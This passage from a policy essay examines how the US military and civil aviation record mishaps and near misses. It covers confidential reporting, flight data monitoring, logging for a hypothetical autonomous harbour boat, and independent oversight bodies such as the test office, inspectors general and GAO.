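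The Army's mishap records are a weak guide to autonomous behaviour. The Army attributes each mishap to materiel, the environment or people. Human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years. In one of Koch's examples of human error, a crew loaded the wrong settings for a lost radio link and pointed an antenna the wrong way, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. The crew made a mistake, but the aircraft's design may also have contributed, because it accepted settings that could leave it flying until its tank was empty. A count of materiel failures alone would leave this case out.

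Cost thresholds also kept most Shadow losses out of the Class A record, which made the aircraft look much safer than it was. Army Times counted 271 Shadow mishaps, of which only one was Class A, a mid-air collision with a C-130 transport over Afghanistan in 2011. The Army lost 69 Shadows that year, but the loss of a Shadow did not by itself cost enough to reach the Class A threshold.

The Department of Defense has also changed the thresholds several times, including through its *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009). The Class A limit has risen from $1 million to $2 million and then to $2.5 million. Damage of $55,000 would have been Class C under the 2019 text and is now Class D. Raising the limits makes sense when repairs become more expensive, but government watchdogs warned before the latest increase that it could obscure the real state of aviation safety,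 according to Army Times' *DoD is rethinking what defines a major aviation accident*. A fall in the Class C rate may reflect better flying or only the higher thresholds.

Even a flawed mishap rate is hard to calculate for the small drones that squads now receive. It requires counts of mishaps and flying hours, and a unit that treats its drones as ammunition may keep neither. The brigade's report in Small Wars Journal recommends that operators record data on each flight, which would at least supply the hours.

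### Recording behaviour instead of damage

American civil aviation already has a reporting form for drone anomalies that applies whether or not they cause damage. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* is for drone operators in certain FAA programmes and covers "minor unexpected events" in normal flying. Operators fill in the form only after a flight with an anomaly. The form supplements the ordinary accident reports, and the FAA promises not to use the data to punish operators. Operators may use a confidential reporting system instead.

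Several of the form's triggers would cover behaviour that Instruction 6055.07 does not. The table applies these triggers to the altered drone's harmless landing and to the harbour boat's turn, omitting "landing" for the boat.

| Trigger on the civil form | Altered drone | Harbour boat |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the planned path | Unclear, because a drone that follows a vehicle has no fixed path | Yes |
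| Crosses its electronic boundary | Only if the squad stood outside it | Only if the buoy lies outside the patrol area |
| Lands outside the designated area | Yes | Not applicable |
| Loses its control link or satellite signal long enough to set off a programmed response | No | No, unless interference caused the turn |
| Any other anomaly that requires a corrective response | Yes, if the operator took over | Unclear, because the boat went back by itself |

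The operator would have to report both events, although neither harmed anyone, and give details that help an engineer. For a departure from the planned path, these include the cause, whether the drone flew too high and whether it strayed more than 50 feet to the side. For a boundary crossing, they include how long the drone stayed outside and what it did next.

The table also shows where a civil form would fail for military autonomy. The form works best when somebody has planned a route, because the more a machine decides for itself, the less there is to compare its behaviour with. A military version could also require a report when an operator takes over, or when a system chooses a new target or switches modes without a command. It would also need to record the software version, because the civil form's general questions cover the drone's registration and the time, place and purpose of the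 flight, which would not distinguish an altered drone from an approved one.

Such triggers would produce many more reports than a damage threshold does. The brigade expected to need more than 150 operators. If each flew ten times a month and one flight in 20 set off a trigger, the brigade would have 75 reports a month. At ten minutes each, these would take 12.5 hours in total. The brigade could manage that, but a sergeant who had to write five in a week would find it irritating. The drone's log could supply the time, position and software version, so the operator would only have to add a sentence about what looked wrong.

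Units could also learn to avoid triggering reports. A commander who disliked the reports could draw a boundary so wide that no drone crossed it, or plan a route so loosely that no turn counted as a deviation. To detect this, someone outside the unit would have to compare a sample of the plans with the recordings.

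## Reporting channels that lower the cost of speaking up

Operators may leave even a well-designed form blank if they expect the report to reach the commander who writes their appraisal. Armed forces and civil regulators have tried to change that expectation by protecting people who report, making reports compulsory and collecting data that nobody has to volunteer. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from crewed aircraft, much of it from civil airlines. Some of the military protections probably do not cover the harbour boat.

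### Safety privilege and the second investigation

After a serious US military mishap, two teams may investigate. The legal team determines who was culpable, and the safety team looks for ways to prevent another mishap, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' investigator training, *Protection of Safety Information*. Nobody may serve on both teams. The safety team shares physical evidence and plain facts with the legal team, but withholds its own analysis and anything a witness said under a promise of confidentiality. A rule called safety privilege keeps this material out of disciplinary cases and lawsuits.

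The promise of confidentiality is narrower than many witnesses probably assume. Under the Department of Defense instruction on mishaps, an investigator must make it explicitly, record it and offer it only where a witness would not otherwise cooperate fully. It covers only what the witness tells the safety team, so the same account repeated to the legal team is not protected. A witness who lies loses protection for the whole statement. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) bars commanders from using privileged material for reprimands, performance reports or promotion decisions. Service members who misuse it commit an offence under military law.

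Court rulings support the privilege. In 1963, when a survivor of an Air Force crash named Machin sought the investigation report, an appeals court protected witnesses' confidential statements but not the factual findings of Air Force mechanics. The Supreme Court called the Machin privilege "well-recognized" in 1984 and held that it also applied to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. The courts reasoned that disclosure could stifle candour, which is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. The nearest figure comes from medicine, where 72 per cent of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from court, as Wei and Heim note, though people do not always act as they say they would in surveys.

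Other units get a sanitised report, without names, date, place or serial numbers. The Naval Safety Command's list of such reports for 2023 to 2025 includes one on the loss of an uncrewed underwater vehicle and one on a near miss during resupply at sea, so the fleet sometimes receives lessons about uncrewed craft and harmless events.

The main weakness is that investigators can usually promise confidentiality only after a mishap. The boat's turn towards the buoy harmed nobody, so it would not lead to a mishap investigation. Air Force investigators cannot promise confidentiality for a hazard report. They can promise it after a drone crash, which counts as an aviation mishap, but for a mishap afloat they need special approval from the service's top safety officials. The Pentagon-wide instruction allows promises more broadly, after mishaps that involve "complex systems", which could include a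 collision by an autonomous boat.

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) includes a partial remedy from Captain John Boone, who directed the Navy's aviation safety school. He suggested that squadrons investigate some near misses, which normally get only a hazard report, as if they had been serious mishaps. A boat company could investigate the turn towards the buoy this way, though its witnesses would still have no promise of confidentiality.

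### Confidential reports to an outsider

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Similarly, a boat crew that reports a problem only to the contractor's technician leaves other units without a warning.

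The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may telephone for more detail, then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions, including accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix the hazard and publishes a newsletter of anonymous accounts.

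Wei and Heim describe the system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and attribute much of the trust in it to NASA's lack of power over airlines. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, which shows that people use it, but not how many accidents it prevented or how many events went unreported. The waiver also skews the reports, because pilots have the most reason to file one after a breach that the FAA might discover anyway.

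The design has worked less well in the rail industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of its scheme, which may explain part of the difference.

The US military's closest equivalent is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which it adapted from the airlines. Aircrew voluntarily report their own errors and other hazards, and the programme protects their identity. Airlines and the FAA run the civil version in partnership with labour unions. American law forbids unions in the armed forces, so no comparable body represents military personnel who file reports.

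In Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, a working group receives ASAP reports alongside recorded flight data, investigates them and recommends action to the command's operations directorate. Its members include safety staff and the office that oversees aircrew evaluations. This puts reports in front of people who can change procedures, but the evaluation office's presence may worry some pilots. The group may also just keep a report for later trend analysis, which can make the person who sent it think it was ignored.

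It is hard to judge whether military ASAP has reduced accidents. A Pentagon instruction required the services to run it, along with flight data monitoring and two other preventive programmes, but the commission found in 2020 that nobody was enforcing the instruction. The services therefore lacked the consistent data needed for a comparison.

The Army's safety centre, USACRC, printed eight reports from the Army's separate near-miss reporting tool in its *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment*. Seven concerned equipment warnings or stray objects, such as the end of a pencil in an engine compartment. In one of these, maintainers had left a temperature gauge above a Black Hawk's tail rotor cables, the crew missed it during their checks, and the helicopter flew a mission with it aboard. Soldiers evidently do report small mistakes by their own unit. The eighth report came from a Black Hawk crew who saw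 a drone pass about 160 feet away. None came from a drone's operators, but eight selected reports are too few to show much about the rest.

### Britain's compulsory reports

British military aviation relies less on voluntary reporting. The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the defence ministry created in 2010 after the Nimrod review, requires people to report occurrences that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. They file a Defence Air Safety Occurrence Report in an electronic system. The unit's safety staff, the regulator and the team responsible for the aircraft type can see the report, and investigators add their findings to the same record. Reporters usually give their names and rely on a policy about how commanders should treat honest mistakes. People who do not trust that policy can use a separate confidential route.

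The British aviation rule makes reporting compulsory, so an operator who files a report is only obeying an order, as with the US Navy's near-miss reports. The report also reaches the people who manage the design, regardless of mishap class. A British crew whose drone landed harmlessly beside a squad would probably have to report it, whereas the Pentagon, in its instruction, only asks staff to consider treating such a landing as a near miss. The British rule would not cover the harbour boat, which is not an aircraft.

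Report counts alone cannot show whether the British rule works. Evidence on compulsory reporting in civilian settings is somewhat better. Research that Wei and Heim cite found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where American companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Many of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

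Boat crews would have a similar loophole, though companies with lawyers are a poor model for them. If the rule requires a report when a boat "leaves its patrol area", crews will not report a turn inside it. Requiring reports also does little if nobody reads the log.

### Flight data monitoring

Investigators used the first flight recorders, which tracked six measurements, to reconstruct crashes. Airlines in Europe and Asia then began to read the recordings from ordinary flights as well. Software flags events such as a steep approach or a hard landing, and analysts look for patterns across many crews. Nobody has to report these events, so they are captured even when a crew member is afraid to report them, forgets them or would not fill in a form.

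The US military has been trying to do the same for two decades through Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA). The defence secretary ordered each service to adopt it in 2005. The Army developed a system called the Aviation Data Exploitation Capability, and a Pentagon instruction made monitoring part of standing policy in 2017. In 2018 the Army withdrew the money, just before the first units were due to receive the system. An opinion article by Army safety staff in the USACRC newsletter is the source for this history, and it gives no reason for the cut.

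The Air Force went ahead with its programme, and each month it analyses about 6.5 terabytes of data from 22,000 flights by crewed and uncrewed aircraft, using government-owned software. Analysts in the major commands alert lower levels when they find a problem. By policy, the programme is non-punitive and must protect crews' identities.

The Army still collects flight data, but uses it to find equipment faults, which cause fewer than 20 per cent of mishaps, according to the article. The article proposes using the data to reduce human error too. In its main example, from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, five Apache helicopters swung to the right at high power and low speed until their crews lost control, and the recorders showed that no crew had pushed the left pedal all the way. The article argues that routine analysis would have revealed this habit earlier and could have saved three of the helicopters.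 That may be right, but an analyst in 2022 would not have known to look at the pedal, and would have had to pick it out from everything else the recorders measured.

The article also describes a 1990s unit that filmed its night flights and reviewed the tapes with the crews, who flew as briefed because they knew someone might watch. The filming was useful, but it was also "big brother" monitoring, which the article assures pilots is not the purpose of the programme.

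In the late 1990s, American civil aviation regulators and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to analyse shared safety data and agree on remedies. It aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years, and the commission reports a fall of 83 per cent by 2007. However, the team's work followed a cluster of disasters in 1994, and an unusually high accident rate tends to fall anyway. Airlines also fitted better terrain-warning equipment during those years. The FAA's programme for pooling data across airlines began only in 2007, so it cannot have caused the fall. The fall is therefore better evidence for the reforms as a whole than for any one reporting channel.

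Before-and-after comparisons of mishap rates can easily mislead, as Army figures show. After a surge in helicopter crashes, the Army held a safety stand-up in April 2024. For the rest of the fiscal year it had 0.86 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, against 1.90 for the year as a whole and an average of 0.84 over the previous five years. The stand-up may have worked, or the rate may have returned to normal on its own. Drone figures are even less stable. The Gray Eagle's Class A rate was 1.55 in fiscal year 2024 and 10.19 in the first weeks of 2025, and each figure reflects a single mishap. A service could test the effect of monitoring more reliably by introducing it in some units a year before others and comparing the two groups.

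### What an autonomous system would need to log

A helicopter's recorder shows what the pilot did with the controls. For the harbour boat, analysts also need to know how the boat's software represented its surroundings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends that operators of AI systems keep tamper-evident records of inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, with a time-stamped history of changes. The table adapts this recommendation to the boat.

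| Record | What it would show about the turn towards the buoy |
|---|---|
| Software version, recognition model and settings | Whether the boat was running the approved threshold of 0.6 or the technician's 0.8 |
| Mode, and every change of mode | Whether it was patrolling, following something or returning home |
| Camera images and the model's output | That the model took the buoy for a small craft, and with what score |
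| Operator commands, overrides and state of the radio link | Whether the operator or the boat ended the detour |
| Time, position and weather | Whether other boats make the same turn at dusk |

Images take up the most storage. The Air Force's figures come to about 300 megabytes per flight. One camera recording at five megabits a second would produce 13.5 gigabytes on a six-hour patrol, some 45 times as much. The boat could keep full video only for the two minutes before and the two minutes after a trigger, such as an override or a change of mode without a command. Each trigger would then need about 150 megabytes. The boat should also save a few random stretches, because triggers catch only behaviour that somebody expected.

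A programme that keeps logs would still need human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Engineers watched those services closely, so a small boat programme might depend on people even more.

The contract has to specify who owns the data. The contractor needs the technical records to repair the model, but it gains if investigators blame the operator, so it should not hold the only copy. The programme office also has a conflict of interest, because it has a delivery date to meet. The best custodian is probably the service's safety centre, which neither buys the boats nor commands the crews. It could keep the full log, give the contractor and the programme office everything except the operator's identity, and let each unit replay its own patrols. For that to work,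 the government has to buy the rights to the data and receive it in a format its own analysts can read.

Operators would still have reason for caution. Under the Pentagon's instruction, an animation made purely from raw recorder data, including routine monitoring data, is not privileged, and officials can generally release it. Even if a safety centre promised not to pass names to commanders, it could not guarantee that a log would never appear in court. Removing names also protects people less in a small unit. If only one operator was on duty at dusk on Thursday, everyone in the company knows whose patrol the analysts are discussing.

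### The dispute over blame

Defenders of protected reporting argue that punishment discourages people from reporting information that would prevent the next accident. The experience of air traffic controllers in the early 1980s, who had to report their own errors through a disciplinary process, is good evidence for this. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to find even when they have full legal powers. Some people worry about being identified even when a reporting system is fully anonymous.

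Critics reply that an organisation can use talk of learning to avoid answering for harm, and their case is strongest when the victims are outsiders. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general found a series of mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Critics expect this outcome when investigators spread the cause of a death across a whole system, although this was not a privileged safety investigation and the drone was under human control.

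When an accident report is withheld, relatives cannot tell whether this is to protect candour, security or the people who made the mistake. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia with civilian engineers aboard, and three widows sued for the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the Air Force could withhold it to protect military secrets, which is a different legal protection from safety privilege. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance, and the families argued that it had contained no real secrets.

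The separate legal investigation is supposed to meet this objection. If the harbour boat injures a kayaker, the technician's confidential statement stays with the safety team, but the legal team can interview the technician again, examine the boat and read the log. How well this works depends on the quality of that other evidence. A crewed aircraft accident usually leaves wreckage, radio traffic and surviving witnesses. But if the cause was a software setting that someone has since changed back, the confidential statement may be the only evidence, and protecting it could mean that nobody is held responsible for the injury.

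A tamper-evident log would ease the conflict considerably. The kayaker's lawyers could use it to prove that the boat was running at 0.8, without needing what the technician told the safety team. The log would also make silence riskier for technicians, because it could expose them. Protecting the report and opening the log are therefore fairly compatible, provided that commanders treat people who come forward better than people whom the log exposes. If they treat both alike, the promise of protection gives people little reason to report.

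### A technician who owns up

A "just culture" policy tries to set out in advance which conduct will be protected and which will be punished. The British psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s. In the version that many organisations use, managers console a person who made an honest slip, coach one who took a risk unknowingly or in the belief that it was justified, and punish one who knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. Managers commonly apply the substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in the same circumstances.

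The threshold on the harbour boat is a hard case because the technician changed it deliberately. The table compares a just culture policy with the FAA's waiver, which covers only unintentional violations. The outcomes are inferences from the general principles.

| What happened before the report | Just culture | FAA-style waiver |
|---|---|---|
| A new crew inherits 0.8 and discovers it is unapproved | No discipline | Covered |
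| A technician sets 0.8 to keep the boat running for an exercise, thinking it harmless, and reports it the next day | Coaching, and a look at why approval takes three weeks | Not covered |
| A technician sets 0.8 after an engineer has warned that the boat may miss kayaks | Discipline | Not covered |
| The second case, but the boat hits a kayaker before the report | Coaching in principle, a legal investigation in practice | Not covered |

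The waiver protects the crew, who know least about the change, but not the technician who made it. A programme office that copied NASA's model for autonomy changes would therefore lose its best source of information. Full immunity is unnecessary. In the earlier example, the crew with altered software stayed silent because they stood to lose 30 points by reporting and 27 by staying silent (strictly, 27 less the benefit of a repair). If owning up halved the 20 points they stood to lose because of the change, they would lose only 20 in total by reporting, and would report.

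The kayaker's injury tests whether commanders will keep their promise. The technician made the same decision with the same knowledge in the second and fourth cases, so a policy that judges conduct should treat both cases alike. Few commanders could explain that equal treatment to the kayaker's family. Many people also think outcomes should count, as they do in criminal law, where killing someone by careless driving is a more serious offence than careless driving alone.

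The substitution test also has a flaw. If half the company's technicians have been using 0.8 for months, any colleague would have done the same, so the test excuses everyone. That is fair to the individual, but the problem on the boats remains. The finding has to go to whoever let the practice spread, who may be the commander applying the test. Someone outside the unit should therefore apply it, ideally with an experienced technician who can judge what was normal.

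### Secrecy, combat and a register of incidents

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They wrote about civil general-purpose AI and doubt that aviation's model will transfer to it easily, but the choices suit a military system well enough. The table applies their framework to military autonomous systems, and the settings and strains it lists are not their advice.

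| Choice | Setting for an autonomous boat | Strain from secrecy or combat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, with a separate legal investigation after harm | One strike can demand both at once |
| Who reports, and to whom | Operators, maintainers and contractors, to the safety centre | Outsiders who were harmed cannot use a classified channel |
| Type of incident | Safety faults, with suspected hacking or jamming copied to security staff | Crews often cannot tell jamming from a fault |
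| How far the danger developed | Harmless anomalies and near misses as well as harm | Crews under fire will skip harmless events |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for a short list of events, voluntary for the rest | Nobody can check compliance if the system is destroyed |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions | Colleagues in a small unit can guess |
| What follows | A reply to the reporter and an alert to every unit with that software | Classification may block the alert |

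Confidential reporting works better than anonymous reporting in classified settings, because people on classified networks usually have to log in under their own names. It also lets an analyst call the reporter back, which is difficult when the report is anonymous. Sanitised alerts work less well under secrecy. Investigators can safely keep the software version, because all twelve boats share it, but "a channel buoy at dusk" may identify the crew, and another unit needs those details. In a joint investigation with an ally, US investigators may not promise confidentiality if the partner country would not protect its copy of the report in a similar way.

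Reports made in combat have to be short. Sidhu and colleagues propose a suitable template, in which the reporter files a brief initial report and can correct it later. The reporter marks some details as known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did before anyone asks why. An operator who suspects they made a mistake could then write "turned towards the buoy, cause unknown" without admitting fault. The Pentagon's instruction also permits promises of confidentiality after friendly fire, so this protection extends to the battlefield.

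Automatic logs work poorly for one-way drones, which destroy their onboard recordings on impact. Only the data transmitted before impact survives, and jamming can cut the link just when the drone starts behaving in a way worth investigating. Ukraine awards its units points for filmed hits, and could also award a few for footage of a drone that behaved oddly and missed.

Someone outside the armed forces who wants to report an incident can turn to several public registers, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. These are civil projects, so a classified event would reach them only through a leak or an official announcement. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, even in civil use. A military register could exist on a classified network without appearing in their sources.

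The Pentagon has at least begun to examine how it handles near misses in general. Its readiness office commissioned a study from the research organisation CNA (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025) to support two Pentagon safety councils. One of them, the Defense Safety Oversight Council, did not meet between fiscal year 2010 and July 2018, according to the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety. The other, the Joint Safety Council, is the kind of body the commission had recommended to set common standards and pool the services' data. If the services add autonomous behaviour to that shared data, they will need to agree on how to count it. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Twelve boats that turn towards buoys every evening for a month could produce one entry or 360, and the choice would greatly affect where an analyst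 ranks the fault in order of urgency.

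## Oversight by people outside the chain of command and the programme

When a fault affects a whole fleet of boats, somebody has to decide whether to stop using them while engineers look for the cause. A unit commander would lose patrols by stopping them, and a programme office would miss its delivery date. The usual remedy is to give the power to stop a system to someone who gains nothing from delivering it.

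Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a new recognition model has a serious fault. The official gains R if the model is delivered on time and loses L if a serious fault surfaces afterwards, so will stop the delivery only if pL > R. With invented values of 5 for R and 50 for L, the official will tolerate up to a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If R is zero, any suspicion is enough to stop the delivery. Independence therefore removes a bias towards delivery but introduces a bias against it, because an overseer who gains nothing from delivery also loses nothing when troops go without the equipment. One answer is to let a more senior official overrule the overseer, but only in a signed document, so that there is a record of who accepted the risk.

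Three things matter in an overseer: independence, access to data and the power to halt a system. Its independence depends on who pays for the office and who decides its staff's next jobs. It has access if it can read logs and question witnesses without the consent of the people it is checking. It has the power to halt if it can stop a system, or at least block the next step, rather than only advise someone else to do so. No American body appears to have all three for a system as small as the harbour boat.

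### Senior reviewers and the test office

The officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 can keep a weapon that needs their approval out of service, unless the deputy secretary waives the review. Their access to data is more limited, because they probably rely mostly on evidence from the service that wants the weapon.

The officials who review weapons have also become less independent. In June 2026 Hegseth created an office to run most drone programmes, and the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) sets up a board to direct it. The board includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, so two of the three officials at each weapon review help direct the office that has to deliver the weapons. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review, chairs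 the board and is the office's direct superior.

The law protects the Pentagon's operational test office better. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for removing the director. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. They may see any record they consider necessary, send observers to any operational test and take their views to the defence secretary without anyone's approval.

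The director has only partial power to halt a programme. A major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on its operational test and Congress has received the report. But the U.S. Code does not require the report to be favourable, so the Department may still buy a weapon that the director has found unfit for combat. The Department can also put a weapon into use before the report is ready. The programme under test pays for the tests, so a programme office that is short of money has a reason to want fewer of them. The harbour boat is too small for these rules to apply automatically, although the director may designate its programme as major.

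The office needs staff to designate more programmes, but it has lost most of its civilian employees. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
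| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The office had filled only 106 of the 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the table overstates the loss of people. Cyber staffing nearly recovered, but staffing for land warfare, which probably covers the Army's drones, did not. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes were cancelled or finished testing. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

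Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and GAO accepted that they had streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they now covered programmes outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports particular gaps in electronic warfare. These gaps matter for drones because jamming often triggers their autonomous behaviour.

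By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid route for prototypes and early fielding, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid tests the law requires. The office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

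GAO identified a risk that cuts to the test office could let defective weapons reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. This is weak reassurance, because a smaller office is less likely to find such a case.

### Inspectors general and the people who complain to them

An operator who thinks the commander is hiding a fault can go to an inspector general. The president appoints the Department of Defense's inspector general, who runs a separate office, while an Army division's inspector general works on the commander's staff. Both can obtain documents and interview witnesses, but neither can take a boat out of service.

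Federal law forbids anyone to stop service members from contacting an inspector general or a member of Congress, or to punish them for a protected disclosure. Other laws protect civilian employees and contractors' staff, but these laws do not always prevent reprisal. In one case described in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations*, a government employee directed a logistics company to remove one of its workers from a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that employee. The technician who services the harbour boat is in a similar position, because the programme office is the contractor's customer.

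Inspectors general have become less secure in their jobs. By October 2025 President Trump had fired at least 17 across the government, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025), and the Pentagon's was among them. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that eight who had sued were dismissed unlawfully, but did not reinstate them.

Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reports that Hegseth told senior officers on 30 September 2025 that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reports that he signed a memo the same day ordering the inspector general to identify people who complain. Inspector general offices must also judge within seven days whether a complaint is credible. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul, Sparks Oversight Alarm*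 reports that they must dismiss complaints they find non-credible, including those that lack new evidence or arrive more than a year after the event. They must also track people who file repetitive or frivolous complaints.

These rules suit a dispute over a promotion better than a software fault. If the logs are on the contractor's server, an operator who reports the same turn towards the buoy three times has no new evidence and may look like a repeat complainant. Investigators are unlikely to obtain and read those logs within a week. If a boat hits a kayak 14 months after the first turn, it will be too late to complain about that turn.

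Hegseth's supporters are reasonably concerned about abuse of the complaint system. StratNews Global reports that some current and former officials agree people use complaints to settle scores, and that an open complaint can hold up a promotion or retirement. One official expected fewer frivolous cases and more time for important ones. But the House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* argues that the seven-day limit conflicts with the 60 days allowed for reviewing reprisal complaints, and that the new reporting structure would encourage retaliation and witness tampering. The letter comes from political opponents, but the two deadlines do differ.

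Anonymous complaints sometimes lead to investigations. The Pentagon's inspector general received three such complaints about an Army major general between 20 and 24 May 2024 and opened an investigation on 6 June, 13 days after the last. Investigators might have judged the complaints credible within seven days, but they could not have assessed the anonymous senders. The Inspector General Act generally bars the office from disclosing an employee's identity without consent, so a memo cannot remove all confidentiality. There appear to be no published figures on how many safety complaints the changes have deterred.

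Older criticism concerns investigators whom commanders appoint. The War Horse's *Watchdogs weary of Trump firing DOD, VA inspectors general* describes Bencs, a whistleblower who lost her position in May 2021, days after a pressure surge at a fuel storage facility that led to a 19,000-gallon leak. She felt that the inspector general's interviewers were trying to disprove her account. Reformers at the Walk the Talk Foundation want a Pentagon inspector general who does not rely on investigators appointed by commanders.

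The DoD Office of Inspector General still examines relevant programmes. Its *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) announced a review of whether the services' counter-drone systems work together. Such reviews can expose a weakness across many units, but they depend on management to act on their recommendations.

### Congress and its auditors

Congress does not depend on the Pentagon for its budget or its members' careers, although some members have drone factories in their districts. It can halt any programme by refusing to fund it, but this is slow and affects the whole programme, so it is of little use against one version of a recognition model.

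Two executive-branch measures could make it harder for Congress to get information. The June memo puts the new drone office in charge of contacts with Congress about its programmes, and the rest of the Department must coordinate with the office before taking part in any. This gives the office with the most to lose from bad news a say in how Congress hears it, though the effect may only be to prevent the services from giving conflicting accounts. According to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Hegseth Establishes New Czar To Oversee Pentagon’s Unmanned Systems Work*, Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work. Whistleblower law still protects an individual operator who writes to a senator.

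GAO works for Congress and has a legal right to agencies' records, but it can only recommend changes, with mixed results. The Pentagon adopted a yearly review of its AI strategy, which met the intent of one earlier recommendation. Another recommendation, to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the Pentagon's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025, when the Pentagon had sent GAO no further information.

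### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is its most direct study of how the Pentagon oversees AI. It examines "Responsible AI", the Department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was supposed to accelerate adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, so the division is a poor example of an overseer with no interest in delivery. Its parent office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Department put the under secretary for research in charge of it.

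The division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. The council that discusses problems across the Department stopped meeting in late 2024 because the division's staff had other priorities, and resumed in August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

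The same audit includes the survey in which six of 10 officials had identified risks and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. Each official answered for one project in a different part of the Department. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's responsible AI tenets, according to KJZZ.

In a random sample, three out of 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of the 378 uses of AI that the Department had reported by February 2026, at 95 per cent confidence. That range does not strictly apply here, because GAO selected the projects. Where the answer was "don't know", someone else on the project may have planned the monitoring. The six who identified risks may have been the more careful teams, for the same reason that Edmondson's open hospital units recorded more errors.

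The survey can support the narrower claim that some military AI projects had reached a federal audit while the responsible official still did not know who would monitor the system in service. The sampling problem does not affect the findings about posts, tasks and the council, because GAO counted all of them.

The Department agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing shortage, but its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. A GAO representative confirmed on 22 October that the Department had done neither. The report had come out only eight days earlier, so this is little evidence that the Department won't follow through.

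### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

The US Navy created a much stronger check after the loss of USS Thresher, though for crewed submarines rather than autonomous systems. The nuclear submarine sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a piping joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested joints with ultrasound only if this would not delay the ship. It tested 145, and 14 per cent fell below standard. At that rate, about 420 joints might have been substandard when the submarine sailed.

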